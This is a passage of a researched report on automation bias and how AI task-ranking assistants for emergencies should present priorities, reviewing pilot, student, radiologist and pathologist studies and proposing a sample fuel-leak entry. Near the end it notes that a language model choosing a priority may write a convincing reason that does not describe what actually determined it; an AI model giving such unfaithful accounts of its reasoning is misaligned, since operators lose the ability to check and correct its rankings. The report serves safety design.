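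A ranked list can cause commission and omission errors at the same time. Suppose a tank is about to overflow, but the software ranks it near the bottom and puts a harmless sensor fault at the top. An operator who starts work on the sensor makes a commission error. If the operator also assumes from the tank's low rank that it can wait, and doesn't check the level, that is an omission error, because the low rank has much the same effect as no alert.

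The experiments below used single prompts, suggested routes or suggested ratings, so applying them to a ranked list takes some inference.

### Students with an unreliable aid

Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students on a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

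Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

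Even so, the aid raised the average score from about 84 to 89 out of 100. Students with the aid got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right, and about six fewer of the 12 on which it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. In an emergency, the items a task manager gets wrong may well be unusual ones where a mistake does serious harm.

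A second experiment tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no significant difference to either error, though the partner also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction also didn't help. Students who learned about the two errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

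### Pilots and a false fire warning

The students had little at stake, but trained pilots have also acted on a false alert. Aviation Today (2000) reports a test in which the alerting system announced a nonexistent engine fire during a simulated flight. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their actions contradicted these answers, though an engine fire is dangerous enough that acting on an unconfirmed warning might sometimes be sensible.

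People may not realise that they have skipped a check. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found in *Automation Bias* that pilots of aircraft with electronic displays were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Asking operators whether they check a machine's ranking is therefore a poor way to find out.

### Pilots and a poor route

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) came closer to testing a ranking, because its pilots had to choose between alternatives. Three groups of ten airline pilots each used a different version of a computer system to change a flight's route. With the first version, pilots sketched routes themselves and the computer calculated the time and fuel. With the second, they could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The third had the same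 tools but also suggested a route automatically.

One flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, faced scattered thunderstorms. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow together. A western route was better. Three groups of ten pilots planned the flight. The eastern route was chosen by one pilot in the group that could only sketch routes, three in the group that could ask for suggestions, and four in the group that received one automatically. With groups this small, a gap at least as large as the one between the first and last groups would occur by chance about 30% of the time, even if both versions of the tool had the same effect.

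Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch routes, so most did not accept the suggestion blindly. But several planned a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the eastern one without examining its risks as strictly. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

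An operator could do the same with a ranked list. After finding a reason to leave the fifth item, the operator might return to the first without asking whether there was a better reason to leave that one.

The computer's suggestions also prevented some errors. On another flight, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 19 went north.

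### Do attention and effort explain it?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that people get worse at monitoring a machine when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Most emergencies create these conditions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

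A ranking probably makes this problem worse. An operator may need to look at one or two instruments to check an alert, but checking that it belongs at the top of a ten-item list also requires knowing something about the other nine items.

Even when people look at the right instrument, they sometimes dismiss the contradictory evidence it shows or fail to take it in.

### What does time pressure change?

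In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. For half the images, they had only ten seconds per image.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. People who had been right on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it. But the limit did seem to make these errors larger. They averaged 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it.

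The 7% figure understates the danger of a wrong AI estimate, because the 280 cases include many in which the AI was right. However, some people might have changed their answers on a second look anyway. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the study doesn't show how many of the changes the AI caused.

Under the time limit, people also moved their estimates further towards the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. So there is direct evidence that time pressure matters, but its effect seems to vary with the task.

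### Does the first item act as an anchor?

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or suggestion you receive. In a statistical model of the final estimates in the pathology experiment, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the person's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50.

This alone doesn't show that people made a mistake, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. Average accuracy improved with the AI, both with and without the time limit. But people still moved their estimates towards the AI's figure when that figure was poor, although less strongly.

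The first item on a list may anchor operators in the same way, but this is an inference. An operator can settle on a percentage between two estimates but has to choose one task to start first. The best evidence that people anchor on a suggested choice is that Layton's pilots returned to the computer's route after rejecting their own.

### Does a good record make people careless?

People have a reason to stop checking a machine that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers deliberately made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists did far worse on those 12.

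All the radiologists saw the same perfect start, so the study can't show how much difference it made. A comparison group that saw some errors in the first ten would help measure it.

The student experiment suggests that trust only partly explains why people follow wrong instructions. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time. The students underestimated this, guessing about 82%, but still followed most of the wrong instructions.

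Trust still seems to have made some difference. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of those wrong instructions (correlation −0.44). Skitka takes this to mean that the students who trusted the aid most made the fewest errors. That appears to be a misreading, because the students estimated how often the aid failed, so a higher estimate meant less trust.

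Commission errors correlated even more strongly (0.66) with students' belief that the aid let them hand over responsibility. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so those who had followed the aid may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

### Are operators afraid of blame?

Fear of blame is a plausible reason to follow a doubtful ranking, but none of these experiments tested it. If someone is hurt, an operator who overrode the ranking may have to justify that choice, while one who followed it can cite the ranking as the reason.

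The closest evidence comes from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who made some pilots formally accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable on their own checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Being accountable for flying well is also different from fearing punishment for overriding a machine.

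People don't seem to need the threat of punishment to follow a ranking. Seattle's dispatchers can ignore a prompt without penalty, but the prompts probably still increased transfers to the nurse line.

### When people ignore good advice

Operators can also ignore a sound ranking, and false alarms give them a reason to. In the Copenhagen trial, most of the cardiac arrest alerts were false and dispatchers made little use of them, though the trial didn't test whether the false alarms were the cause.

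A busy operator may have good reason to skip such alerts. If 18% of alerts are real, as in Copenhagen, and each takes two minutes to check, the operator needs about 11 minutes of checking to find one real emergency. That is clearly worthwhile for a cardiac arrest, but it may not be for a minor equipment fault during an alarm flood.

People may also reject advice because they already have their own answer. The pathology staff changed their earlier judgement to match the AI's side of the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 cases, and the AI was right in 29 of those. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the staff seemed reluctant to accept contradictory advice whether it was right or wrong.

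*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. GPT-4 is an old model, and as models improve, rejecting their correct advice will do more harm.

### When is each error more likely?

The type of mistake a machine makes should affect how people respond to it. Operators learn to ignore its alerts if many are false alarms, and stop assuming that no alert means no problem if it often misses things. If both mistakes are rare, they have little reason to check whether an alert is correct or whether the machine has missed something.

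The student and Copenhagen results fit this pattern. The students followed most of the wrong instructions from an aid that was usually right, while the dispatchers barely responded to alerts that were usually wrong. But the people, tasks and stakes were also very different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A poorly calibrated ranking could cause both errors in the same operator. Suppose a plant rates a third of its alarms high priority, as the Energy Institute's figures suggest many do. The operator may learn that most high-priority alarms are harmless and respond to them slowly. Low-priority alarms are harmless even more often, so the operator may stop checking them. The operator would then respond slowly to a real emergency that the software correctly rated high priority, and might not respond at all to one it mistakenly rated low.

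### Do experts resist errors better than novices?

They usually do, but not well enough to make a wrong suggestion safe. Dratsch and colleagues' results show both:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

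The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of those mammograms wrong. Correct suggestions may have caused part of the gap between the columns by improving ratings. The comparison can't show how much, because it doesn't include ratings made without any suggestion.

In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants also relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it fully), those with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, after the researchers accounted for confidence. This figure is imprecise because the least experienced group had only two people. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an operator's confidence in a ranking isn't good evidence that they have checked it.

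*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports similar findings from other medical research. Trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI advice more often than specialists did. In a simulated test of 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations made their diagnoses less accurate than they were with no AI.

Experience seems to help less when the main problem is that people fail to look. Parasuraman and Manzey found poor monitoring among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not fix it. Layton and colleagues saw no apparent link between experience and performance among their pilots, who had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Specialists can often recognise a wrong answer when they see it, but that skill doesn't help with items further down the list that they never examine.

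### Do the laboratory results apply to real work?

Some studies may exaggerate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had good reason to finish quickly, on unfamiliar tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker bias or none.

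*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. The researchers compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with the notes of those who did not, and found no systematic differences. This is evidence against routine copying, but it is weaker evidence about rare, dangerous errors, because a few bad decisions could go undetected among hundreds of ordinary notes.

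However, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which wrong advice from a language model biased physicians' diagnoses. Professional training therefore doesn't remove the danger, although working emergency staff may well do better than the students did. None of these recent studies asked experts to work through a ranked list of competing emergencies, which would be the most useful test of a task manager.

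### Will the person in charge catch a bad ranking?

A person who checks an aid's ranking sometimes catches its mistakes, but a designer shouldn't treat that person as an independent safeguard. In the student experiment, the aid failed to announce six events in every 100, and students without the aid missed 3% of those six. If the two failure rates were independent, a student and the aid together would miss about 0.18 events in 100. The students actually missed 2.44, nearly 14 times as many, because they were less vigilant when they had the aid.

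A careful check can also fail if it depends on the same faulty data as the ranking. The Flight 32 crew checked their displays before following ECAM's instruction to disconnect two hydraulic pumps, and still didn't discover that the pumps' hydraulic system was working normally. They would have needed evidence that didn't come through the damaged wiring to justify overriding the instruction.

An organisation that relies on human oversight should measure how well that oversight works. It could put known errors into rankings during simulator sessions with a realistic workload and count how many the operators correct. The sessions should also include correct rankings that look odd. Otherwise, an operator who reversed every surprising ranking would get a perfect score, but in real work would delay emergencies that the software had ranked correctly.

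## What should an assistant tell the operator along with the ranking?

If an assistant gives only an ordered list of tasks, the operator has to investigate each one or accept the order. The assistant can make a wrong ranking easier to catch by also giving its reasons for a task's rating or place in the order, how uncertain its estimates are, and how much work each task will take. But every extra line takes time to read, and in an emergency the operator may need that time to act.

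### What published guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance comes from aviation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) lists 165 requirements for AI that works alongside pilots or air traffic controllers. They are grouped into 17 categories, although the category counts add up to 167. Kirwan phrases the requirements as questions for a design team, partly because nobody is sure yet how best to meet many of them.

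Several of the questions apply directly to a ranked list. The first in this table comes from *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the question set. The others come from the 2025 paper.

| Subject | Wording |
|---|---|
| Priority | "Do any alerts / warnings given signify their priority and time-urgency?" |
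| Changing the order | "Can the human monitor and adjust the AI's goal formulation/prioritisation?" |
| Rationale | In complex situations, does the AI offer "a diagnosis and rationale", with the root cause, a solution and the likely consequences? |
| Uncertainty | "Is the information/decision offered accompanied by uncertainty estimates upon request?" |
| Trade-offs | "If the AI is making trade-offs, are these made visible to the human?" |

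Kirwan also asks whether the explanation uses the operator's own terms and comes in several levels of detail, and whether the operator can see data the AI ignored.

Kirwan publishes three of the seven requirements for abnormal events and emergencies. First, the workload should let people stay ahead of events, except for short periods. Second, people should still understand the situation, including what the AI is doing and why. Third, both the person and the AI should be able to identify which tasks are critical to safety and when safety is under threat.

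None of the published questions requires the software to show how complex a task is or how long it will take. Kirwan mentions complexity only as a reason to give a fuller explanation. This gap is serious for a task manager, because the best order can depend on whether a task takes four minutes or eight. A designer would have to add each task's steps and expected duration.

Other guidance is broader. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on AI in 2024, and 51 of Kirwan's requirements overlap with EASA's. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) summarises EASA's aims as keeping people in charge, documenting who does which task, and giving users timely information that they can understand. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) lists two-way communication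 about goals and rationale among the principles from NASA research on teams of people and machines. The *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, groups task prioritisation with communicating goals and sharing progress towards them, and covers information sources separately, under trust.

The guidance therefore agrees that operators need reasons, but it leaves designers to decide how much to show during an emergency.

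### An assistant for startled pilots

Kirwan tried the requirements on prototypes from HAIKU, an EU-funded project that ran from September 2022 to August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes the work of its 15 partners on six assistants for cockpits, control towers, airports and city air traffic.

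One of them, FOCUS, helps a pilot who is flying alone and has been startled by something like a lightning strike. The pilot may think less clearly for about 20 seconds after such a shock. FOCUS detects the startle with body sensors and tracks the pilot's gaze with an eye tracker. If the pilot is neglecting an important instrument, FOCUS highlights it, in effect showing only the top item on a list.

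In December 2023, the design team at ENAC, a French civil aviation university, went through the requirements in a one-day session. The team had just finished its first simulator trials, with five pilots. For each requirement, the team answered yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and gave a reason. The session raised 27 issues for the team to consider, including how the pilot could keep an overview of the whole emergency and whether the highlights might interfere with other alerts. An earlier version of Kirwan's paper also lists the value of having the AI set priorities during the emergency.

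The answers about explanations are the most useful for designing a ranked list. FOCUS summarised its assessment of the situation on a tablet to the captain's left, so an explanation was available, but in the first trials the pilots did not use the tablet because the emergency left them no time. The pilots also found the red highlighting too strong and suggested a voice to back up the highlights, so the team added short callouts such as "vertical speed".

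An explanation can meet a requirement and still be useless in the first seconds of an emergency. Kirwan suggests that pilots might have more time for explanations during less clear-cut events, such as electronic failures. Ranking several tasks is closer to that situation, but the operator still has to be able to understand the first thing they read without the explanation.

The team was also judging its own design. It acknowledged that a startled pilot only reacts, but it still answered yes to the question about staying ahead of events because the question allows exceptions for short periods. A session like this is good for finding problems, but it can't show that a design is safe.

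### What busy controllers wanted

Another HAIKU assistant, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), is closer to a task manager because it suggests the order in which up to three aircraft at a time should use an airport's only runway. It updates the order when something changes. If an arriving aircraft speeds up, for example, ISA may suggest that it land before another takes off, and explain that the gap for the take-off has become too short.

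*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) reports a test with eight tower controllers in a simulator of Alicante airport, where traffic reached 40 take-offs and landings an hour. The controllers generally liked the explanations and found them clear, but wanted them shorter or replaced by symbols, with less detail shown by default. Some also wanted them earlier, to leave more time to react.

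They also asked the designers to clarify what the blinking and exclamation marks meant. In the 2024 review, the design team had answered yes to the question about showing priority and time-urgency, because "the blinking signifies the time urgency". By then or later, ISA also used blinking to show that it was recalculating the order and to warn of a controller's mistake. Because blinking has three meanings, a controller can't tell from it how urgent something is. Showing the minutes left would avoid this problem.

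ISA did not show how uncertain its suggestions were. It also did not show trade-offs, because the designers thought they would take too much of a controller's attention during live work. The designers suggested adding both to the more detailed levels of explanation. That is reasonable for most trade-offs, but if the software has abandoned one task to save another, the operator needs to know immediately, while there is still time to call for help.

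The controllers' approval doesn't show that the explanations would help them reject a bad sequence. Stroeve and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether controllers detect ISA's errors.

### Recommendations or continuous support?

An assistant could also give operators much of the information before an emergency begins. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Recommendations* with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose another airport after a problem kept them from reaching their destination.

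All the pilots had a map of nearby airports and a table showing each airport's runway, weather, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The researchers compared four versions of the system:

| Version | During normal flight | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | No AI support | Airports in ranked order, with up to three recommended |
| Continuous support | Possible problems at nearby airports highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, with no recommendation |
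| Both | Possible problems highlighted | Highlights and recommendations |
| Baseline | No AI support | Table and map without AI |

The recommendations came with reasons. A yellow mark meant an airport barely met a criterion, such as having enough fuel left, and a red mark meant it failed to meet it. Pilots could change the criteria or sort the table themselves.

With continuous support, pilots thought more about matters outside the system's data. They also accepted this support more readily than recommendations, and decided faster when they had both. According to the researchers, recommendations encourage people to start with the machine's answer and then look for reasons to accept or reject it, while pilots who already know the surrounding airports can start with the situation. This way of reasoning could still be disrupted, so the benefit wasn't guaranteed.

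Zhang and colleagues had also expected continuous support to make pilots less likely to follow bad advice, but they don't list this among their main findings. The study also can't show how much the reasons helped, because every version with AI had yellow and red marks. Testing recommendations with and without the marks would show this.

Task-management software could still use an idea from the study by showing the operator, during quiet periods, which backup systems are already out of service or which tank has the least spare room. When an alarm sounds, the operator would then already know part of the reason for the ranking and have less to read. This fits the National Academies' conclusion that AI that helps people understand events is less likely to leave them out of touch with the system than AI that makes decisions for them.

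This works only for problems that develop from a known state. It would not have prepared the crew of Flight 32 for the engine explosion.

### Do reasons and confidence figures help people reject bad advice?

The evidence for giving reasons with a ranking is mixed. Zhang and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that explanations often led people, including experts, to trust an AI blindly. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce this overreliance under certain conditions, but it is unclear how often real work meets them. In another experiment, letting people explore an explanation interactively did not reduce overreliance.

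A likely reason is that people don't think hard about the explanation. A sentence such as "ranked first because pressure is high" sounds sensible even when the pressure gauge is broken. An explanation helps the operator reject a wrong ranking only if it points to something that could prove the ranking wrong.

Confidence figures have a better record. Several experiments found that they helped people decide when to follow an AI. But the figures have to be well calibrated, so that ratings given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the software gives 100 ratings at 90% confidence and 30 are wrong. An operator who checks only ratings below 80% would check none of these, so the display would have made the errors harder to find.

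For a task manager, a range of minutes is often more useful than a percentage. An operator who sees "between 5 and 40 minutes left" knows that the task may be urgent and that a better measurement is worth having, but can't tell from "70% confident" what is uncertain or what to do about it.

Researchers have also tried making people think before they see or accept advice, by asking for their own answer first or by imposing a delay. These methods reduce overreliance, but people dislike them and get no help while they wait. A ten-second delay on each of 40 alarms would add up to nearly seven minutes.

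A delay, like the captain's ten-second pause on Flight 32, makes more sense before an action that is hard to undo. A task manager could prompt a similar pause before an engine shutdown, but not before turning on a pump that the operator can turn off again.

Most of these experiments used simple, artificial tasks and people without specialist knowledge, so they can't show how much a confidence figure would help a plant controller in an alarm flood. Two designs from hospitals suggest that it might help to give experts something to check instead of an argument to accept. One, for finding tumours, shows pathologists the suspicious parts of an image without giving a diagnosis. Its designers set it to flag even slightly suspicious areas, so that finding nothing in them would be good evidence that the rest was clear. The other, a proposed redesign of a sepsis tool, would suggest laboratory tests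 that could reduce the uncertainty about a patient.

### A sample entry for a fuel leak

For example, suppose a twin-engine airliner is crossing an ocean, and the nearest suitable airport is 120 minutes directly behind it. In the last 20 minutes, the fuel gauges have fallen by 3,000 kg, but the flow meters show that the engines used only 2,000 kg. The missing 1,000 kg suggests a leak of 50 kg a minute. The gauges aren't exact, so the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 kg a minute.

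The aircraft has 17,000 kg of fuel left. The engines use 100 kg a minute, so flying back takes 12,000 kg, and the crew wants to land with a reserve of 2,000 kg. That leaves 3,000 kg to spare. If the aircraft turns back now, the crew has about 60 minutes (range 50 to 75) to stop the leak before it starts using the reserve. This example assumes that shutting down one engine doesn't change the speed or the total fuel used. Real software would need the aircraft's figures for flying on one engine.

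Turning back is much more urgent than these 60 minutes suggest. Each minute flown away from the airport uses 150 kg, including the leak, and adds 100 kg to the fuel needed to return. If the crew turns one minute late, the spare fuel is down to 2,750 kg, which lasts 55 minutes, so the deadline for stopping the leak moves from minute 60 to minute 56. A single rating for "fuel leak" would hide the difference between a simple turn that should happen now and a longer checklist that can wait a little.

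The pilots could see this version first:

> There is probably a fuel leak on the left side. Turn back now. Start the leak checklist within 25 minutes. Do not transfer fuel. If the leak continues, fuel may run out before landing.

It has 27 words. At four words a second, a pilot could read it in about seven seconds. The pilots could open the full version on request:

| Part of the entry | Details |
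|---|---|
| Action | Turn back towards the airport, 120 minutes away. Then use the fuel-leak checklist. |
| Time left | 60 minutes to stop the leak (range 50–75), if the aircraft turns back now. |
| Harm if delayed | Each minute before turning brings that deadline about 4 minutes closer. If the leak never stops, fuel runs out about 7 minutes short of the airport. |
| Steps and duration | Six steps: 5 minutes of work and 10 of watching the gauges. Could take 25. Start by minute 45, or by minute 25 to be safe. Do not interrupt the engine shutdown. |
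| Linked items | Fuel imbalance alert. Do not transfer fuel to the left side. |
| Evidence | In 20 minutes, the tanks lost 3,000 kg and the engines used 2,000 kg. The extra loss is from the left tank. Readings are 1 minute old. |
| Unknown | Whether the left gauge is faulty, and whether the leak is in the engine or the tank. Quickest check: look at the left wing. |
| What would move it | Up: a faster leak, or a leak in the tank. Down: new readings match engine use and nobody can see a leak. |

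The report gives two start times because the time left and the length of the checklist are both uncertain. The best estimates are 60 minutes left and 15 minutes for the checklist, so the crew should start by minute 45. The safer start time is minute 25, based on the shortest time left, 50 minutes, and the longest checklist, 25 minutes. The short version shows the safer time. The full version shows both, so the crew can see how much flexibility they have if another task needs the same minutes.

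The short version should include the warning about transferring fuel because the leak will also trigger a fuel imbalance alert as the left tank empties. A pilot who dealt with that alert separately might move fuel to the left side, where it would leak away.

The "unknown" line guards against the opposite mistake, shutting down a healthy engine over an ocean. The crew might do this because a faulty gauge could produce the same numbers as a leak. Nearly all the pilots in the false-fire test shut down an engine based on one message. Here the crew can turn back at once, because turning is easy to reverse, and look at the wing before deciding whether to shut down the engine.

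The leak's location also matters, because shutting down the engine and closing its fuel valve could stop a leak in the engine but not one in the tank. If the fuel keeps disappearing after the shutdown, the entry should change immediately to show that the action has failed. Kirwan's requirements include making it clear whether an action has resolved the problem. The crew would then need a new plan, because at 50 kg a minute the tanks would run dry before the plane reached the airport.

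A language model could put these facts into words, but the numbers should come from the gauges and the calculation. If the model chooses a priority and then writes a reason for it, as in SAP's task manager, the reason may sound convincing even if it doesn't describe what determined the priority. Kirwan's requirements don't cover this danger, because they currently leave out language models.

### Would operators be better off without the reasons?

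There is a good case for showing the operator less. The full entry, with its labels, has about 180 words and takes around 45 seconds to read. Ten would take seven and a half minutes, and some of the items could be overdue by then. Full entries might also make the ranking look justified and raise the operator's confidence in it without making it any better.

Keeping most of the detail in a second version answers the first part of this objection. Ten short entries would take a little over a minute, and the operator would normally need only the first few. Veyrié and colleagues similarly placed brief reasons next to the action the controller has to approve or reject in an air traffic assistant for non-critical tasks. Their paper describes the design but doesn't show whether the reasons improved controllers' decisions.

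But a second version doesn't help an operator who never opens it, and the pilots using FOCUS had no time to look at theirs. The short version therefore has to include anything that could change the next action, even if that makes the entry a few words longer. For the leak, that includes the word "likely" and the warning about transferring fuel. The exact fuel readings can go in the second version.

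It is harder to keep operators from trusting a ranking more than it deserves. An entry that lists only the evidence for its own ranking encourages that trust. Also naming the biggest doubt and the quickest way to check it should be safer, because it gives the operator a reason to look beyond the list. The research makes this plausible, but none of these studies tested such an entry. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction did not help the students in Skitka's experiment, so a doubt worded the same way in every entry would probably become just as easy to ignore.

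Operators would still trust the ranking if the assistant left out its reasons. The same students followed most of the wrong instructions from an aid that gave no reasons. A bare ranking also makes it harder for a careful operator to find the error, because the screen doesn't show that the order depends on one gauge.

On balance, a short entry with a time, a consequence and any serious doubt seems better than either a bare list or a full explanation for every item. An airline or plant could check this by comparing three groups of operators in its simulator sessions with planted errors. One group would see only the order, the second would also see the short entries, and the third could also open the full explanations. The airline or plant should count each group's mistakes and time how long they take to start the most urgent task.
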